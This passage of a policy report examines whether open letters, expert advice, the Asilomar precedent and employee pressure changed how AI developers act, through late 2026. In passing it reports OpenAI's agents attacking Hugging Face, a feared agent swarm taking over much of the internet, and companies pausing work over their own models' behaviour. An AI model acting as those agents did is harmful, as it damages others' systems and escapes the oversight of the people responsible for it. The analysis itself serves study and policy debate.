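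| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Seven companies made commitments at the White House; three published safety frameworks |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000, including Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | OpenAI set a date for a fully automated AI researcher; Microsoft formed a superintelligence team |

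OpenAI seems to have followed its existing plan after the pause letter, neither doing what the letter asked nor giving anything up. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he also said that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Musk signed the letter, then announced xAI that July and released its first chatbot in November.

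In the October 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher argued that campaigners for a pause lacked a coherent policy and that responsible scaling policies supplied one. The criticism is partly fair, since the letter did not specify how anyone would verify a pause or decide when it could end. Its signatories also had almost no way to make a company stop, while ARC Evals had a proposal that companies could use right away.

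The extinction statement is a single sentence that calls for no specific action. That helps to explain why three rival chief executives could sign it, but it also means that no later action can count as carrying it out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in charge of that work the following May. Even if the statement influenced that promise, it is hard to argue that the influence lasted.

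The statement may have had more effect on governments. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly, and about a week later his government announced the first international AI safety summit. But he had met the heads of the same three companies a few days before the statement appeared, so he was already interested.

Developers did close to the opposite of what the superintelligence statement demanded. OpenAI announced its goal of an automated researcher six days after the statement came out. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in August and September 2026, but they cited their own models' behaviour as the reason and planned to resume. The demand has had more success in politics. Members of Congress were calling for a ban by November 2026, though the attack on Hugging Face had given them a more immediate reason.

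### Advice that a governor had asked for

The California report of June 2025 had an advantage over open letters because Governor Newsom had asked the group that wrote it for advice. He had just vetoed SB 1047 and needed a bill he could sign. He picked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford as one of the group's three leaders, and since she had publicly opposed SB 1047, the technology industry could hardly dismiss the group as alarmist.

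Successive versions of SB 53 show what the group changed. The version the state Senate passed 37–0 in spring 2025 dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. The experts published their final report on 17 June, and three weeks later Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the group's advice. The final law kept one of these, on disclosing capability thresholds, but not the yearly audits.

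The order of events and the match between the group's proposals and the law are strong evidence that the group influenced the legislature. It doesn't deserve credit for the whole law, because Wiener had wanted safety plans and outside audits since SB 1047, but it changed which parts of his programme could pass. The group had less effect on the developers, since the largest ones already published safety frameworks and the new duties added little burden.

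Because the advice is in a statute, which a developer can't repeal, it should last longer than a company's promise. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its own bill before SB 53 became law, so California's influence there is clearest in later amendments to that bill.

### The warning about automated research

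Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They define an intelligence explosion as recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of progress into months or less. The group included Hinton and Bengio; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and senior scientists at Microsoft and Meta. Those from the companies all signed as individuals.

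Their argument depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. If AI does the research, better software amounts to more effort, so each improvement leads to further improvement. If r is 1.5, one doubling leads to 1.5 more, then 2.25, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, one doubling leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and progress fades out after about five doublings in all.

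Studies of three areas of AI research put r, a measure of the returns to research, between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董 in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. If those returns persisted after AI research were fully automated, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The researchers say that shortages of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this acceleration.

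They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and make those companies report how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing and to what extent AI makes the important decisions. InfoCom reports that they also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow and a way to interrupt high-stakes experiments. 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, adds that they asked for emergency plans for job losses and international instability.

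OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). The White House Accord followed the next day, too soon to be a response. Some of the ideas were also already circulating. For example, Dario Amodei had promised in his essay of 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

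The closest match so far is the recommendation that California's experts made in November on disclosing and capping automated research. Newsom ordered their work because of the summer's incidents, so the paper may have contributed to the recommendation but did not start the work. The paper is also linked to California's policy debate through Dawn Song, who co-wrote it and advised Ziosi and colleagues on their November report.

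By 1 December no legislature had turned the paper's proposals into law, but nine weeks is a short time for that. Newsom's expert group took nine months to write its report, and SB 53 took another three months to pass. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait is hardly evidence of outside pressure, since one of the company's founders co-wrote the paper.

The 2025 group had an easier task, because it was advising one governor, who controlled the outcome, on duties close to what companies already did. The 2026 paper was addressed to every government at once and asked for powers that none had used. President Trump had already told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, which rules out American support for the international agreements the paper calls for.

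### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have stopped dangerous research before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

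In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more protection it needed, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. The following year the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

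Asilomar passes all four tests. Berg made his request before laboratories acted, and they did what he asked, although scientists in a competitive field lost months of work. The grant rules still exist in a looser form. The method has also influenced AI, where Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

The conditions were very different, though. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own, so he was asking colleagues to accept a restraint he had already accepted. Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter were not training large models themselves. The biologists also depended on public money, which gave the government a simple way to enforce the rules. Genentech, the company that did most to turn the technique into a business, was founded only in 1976, and the grant rules never bound private companies by law. AI developers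 had paying customers and billions of dollars from investors before anyone asked them to pause.

Biologists were also able to relax their rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. A pause is easier to accept if it is likely to be short. AI developers can't expect a short one, since each new model tends to have more dangerous abilities than the last.

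The 2026 paper is closer to Berg's letter than the earlier appeals were, because some of its authors help run the research they are worried about. But they asked governments to set limits and did not promise to stop any of their own work.

### Whether the warnings backfired

Some critics argue that people who warned about AI made the danger worse by inspiring others to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped Google's DeepMind get its early funding.

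Funders concerned about AI risk also put money into AI companies. Open Philanthropy, which was making grants to reduce the risks from AI, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more weight on safety founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led its first big funding round.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then pushed Google to rush out its own chatbot, and Anthropic became a third strong competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The founders' statements and the investors' money are better evidence of outside researchers' influence than any of the public letters, but that influence was toward greater risk.

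The founders reply that somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders. They also argue that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that a leading company can set an example. Some of Anthropic's actions support this argument. The company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, and a year later it published the first safety framework. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals might have found no company willing to try its idea.

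Google's history supports both sides. Its researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017, and it had a capable chatbot by 2021, so the technology would have arrived without OpenAI. But Google kept that chatbot from the public until ChatGPT put it under pressure to compete, which suggests that OpenAI brought the commercial race forward, though nobody knows by how much. A few months would matter little, but several years could have given researchers time to develop safeguards that they still lack.

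Any company in a race can also use "someone else would have done it" as an excuse, and the excuse gets weaker each time the company is the first to take a risky step. The founders have to show that they behave better than whoever would have taken their place. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 supports that claim, but its retreat from the promise to pause weakens it. Researchers may need to take more care over what they publicise. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful can also convince ambitious people and investors that it is worth building, whereas a better test for dangerous abilities gives hardly anyone a reason to start another laboratory.

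## What employees have changed from inside

Employees can put pressure on a developer that outside researchers can't, because the company needs them to build its next model. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire those who do. The invented company was $150 million short of buying a safeguard. If 30 senior researchers threatened to leave over it, and each departure would cost $5 million in recruiting and lost time, the company would stand to lose $150 million by refusing, so it would do equally well whether or not it bought the safeguard.

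Staff also learn about failed tests and missing safeguards long before outsiders do, and their warnings can appear in lawsuits. In his complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes current and former employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

People who turn a company down can influence it too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no examples. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would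 mislead the other company about what recruits want.

Several things weaken employees' leverage. Developers pay staff partly in shares, usually earned over several years, so anyone who resigns early gives up money. Confidentiality terms can stop former employees from explaining why they left. If the most worried employees resign, the company may replace them with people who worry less.

AI could further weaken employees' leverage. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For now this may give the remaining researchers more leverage, since losing one of them does more harm to a company that relies on fewer people. But once AI can also choose and run the experiments, a threat to resign will lose most of its force.

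OpenAI's employees showed how much power they had in November 2023, after the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. The board they opposed was the only body that could overrule the company's commercial interests. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt, though nobody can say how much the money mattered to them.

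### Project Maven

Employees' best-known victory on military AI was at Google. In 2017 the company agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to design AI for weapons. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million, but managers had discussed internally how the work might grow to $250 million a year. The protest did well on three of the four tests of influence, because Google acted after staff asked, did most of what they wanted, and gave up possible revenue.

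In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge its employees had won less than seven years earlier. The Defense Department had meanwhile continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google's employees had also lost some of their power by then. When some of them protested in April 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, the company fired about 50 of them and kept the contract.

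When employees at one company protest, its rivals can still take the work. To address this, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter on military AI in 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Defense Department's terms. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This is much the same problem as in the two-developer game.

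### OpenAI's exit terms

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

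Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on controlling superintelligence, left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later the news site Vox published OpenAI's exit terms, under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they didn't promise not to criticize the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms, and within a week the company had released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

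The departures, Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage explain this change better than the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). People often credit the letter, but it came out on 4 June, after OpenAI had already backed down. OpenAI also had little to give up, since it said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

The Hill counted 13 signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous. They wanted every developer, not only OpenAI, to:

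- drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Their ideas made the most progress in law. SB 53 gave some staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company and protected them if they reported to the state, but it did not protect people who went to the press.

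### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). These tools might include ways to verify that every company had slowed down.

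The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by September. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even with these leaders on the list, 267 of the 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

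The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they wanted governments to make one possible in case the world needed it later.

This made the statement easy for employers to support. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement was therefore partly the companies' own message to Washington. The Maven letter is much stronger evidence of pressure from employees, because in it staff asked their employer to give up a contract.

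Some staff wanted more. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, resigned in September, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) also reports that a safety lead at the company had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

### The promise to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He said that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too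 weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

Amodei proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. They could publish without the company's editorial control, although it could remove sensitive information. Infobae points out that Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger, but Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

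Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk said that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google, Meta and xAI took on a weaker duty when they signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor but doesn't entitle the auditor to employee-like access.

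OpenAI and Anthropic were less generous in negotiations than in public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

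By the start of December both companies had evaluators under agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | A METR team began to get employee-like access in October | Selected models, code, data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the assessment |
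| Publication | METR publishes its own results | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Main weakness | Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Each assessment covers only what OpenAI has agreed to |

Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had warned against this kind of tie. Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit METR is stronger evidence that it is keeping its promise, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its risk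 assessments.

OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on how they can use what employees tell them. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal.

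Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who rely on interviews would learn less from frightened staff.

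Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. InfoCom reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

If a new model would bring in $180 million a week, as in the earlier invented example, a six-week delay would cost about $1.1 billion. The true cost could be far lower, because the company may make up the time later and still has other models to sell, including two it released in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

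### What moved the companies

The attack on Hugging Face explains the summer's pauses better than the staff statement does. On 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors and called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, but it and OpenAI paused training only after the July attack. Axios reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Employees' concerns may also have contributed. Fortune (2026) writes that the companies acted "partly in response" to them, although the staff statement had not asked for a pause.

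Staff may have had more influence on what executives were willing to say. Amodei named his essay after the statement and linked to its website. CNBC notes that he published the essay after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced their fears. But he had signed the statement himself, so he may have influenced his employees as much as they influenced him. Fortune reported Coxon's resignation only three days before the essay came out. That is little time to plan and write 3,800 words on a change of company policy, so the resignation probably affected the essay's timing more than its content.

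Anthropic and OpenAI had the most signatories and also made the strongest promises about evaluators. This could be because staff pressure worked, but it could also be because the two companies employ more people who worry about AI, or because their managers were more willing to let staff sign.

Anthropic's own interests explain some of the details. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and letting in evaluators is much less of a burden than slowing down. The most burdensome measures mainly depend on rivals or governments acting too, as you would expect from a company that feared falling behind. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine, because Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The later six-week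 delay is some evidence against his view, but it is weak because the company went on releasing models.

Most likely, the attack made executives act, and their commercial interests limited what they did. The statement probably contributed by showing each company that senior people at its rivals were worried too. That would have made it safer for Altman to agree with Amodei in public within hours.

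### Legal protection for staff who report dangers

California's SB 53 protects employees from some of the risks of reporting safety concerns, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Data Privacy and Security Insider describes the protection more broadly, as covering "employees who report safety concerns or violations". The act does not cover an engineer who works on a chatbot's speed and happens to see a falsified safety test, though California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report lawbreaking.

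Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve lawbreaking, so employees can report risks that the developer's framework leaves out. The developer may not punish the employee or use a contract to prevent the report.

Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, update the person who made the report every month, and pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. If a fired employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

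SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to fix the problem. It doesn't protect those who report to journalists or outside evaluators. If Balesni and Korbak are right about why OpenAI fired them, the law may not help them, because METR and Apollo are outside evaluators. A legislature that wants evaluators to work inside companies could protect staff who answer evaluators' questions.

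CalMatters reports that in November Governor Newsom's experts recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors do some of the testing on new models, and a company can end their work more easily than it can dismiss an employee. Former employees have no job to lose, but they may still hold shares or have signed exit agreements, as OpenAI's did in 2024. The change could also protect outside evaluators hired as contractors, depending on its wording.

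New York's attorney general has encouraged AI employees to come forward. In November she set up a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act and other AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The act has no whistleblower protections, so employees who come forward will have to rely on the state's general labour law if their employer retaliates.

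It is too early to say how often employees have used SB 53. Reports to the attorney general are confidential, and his office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.
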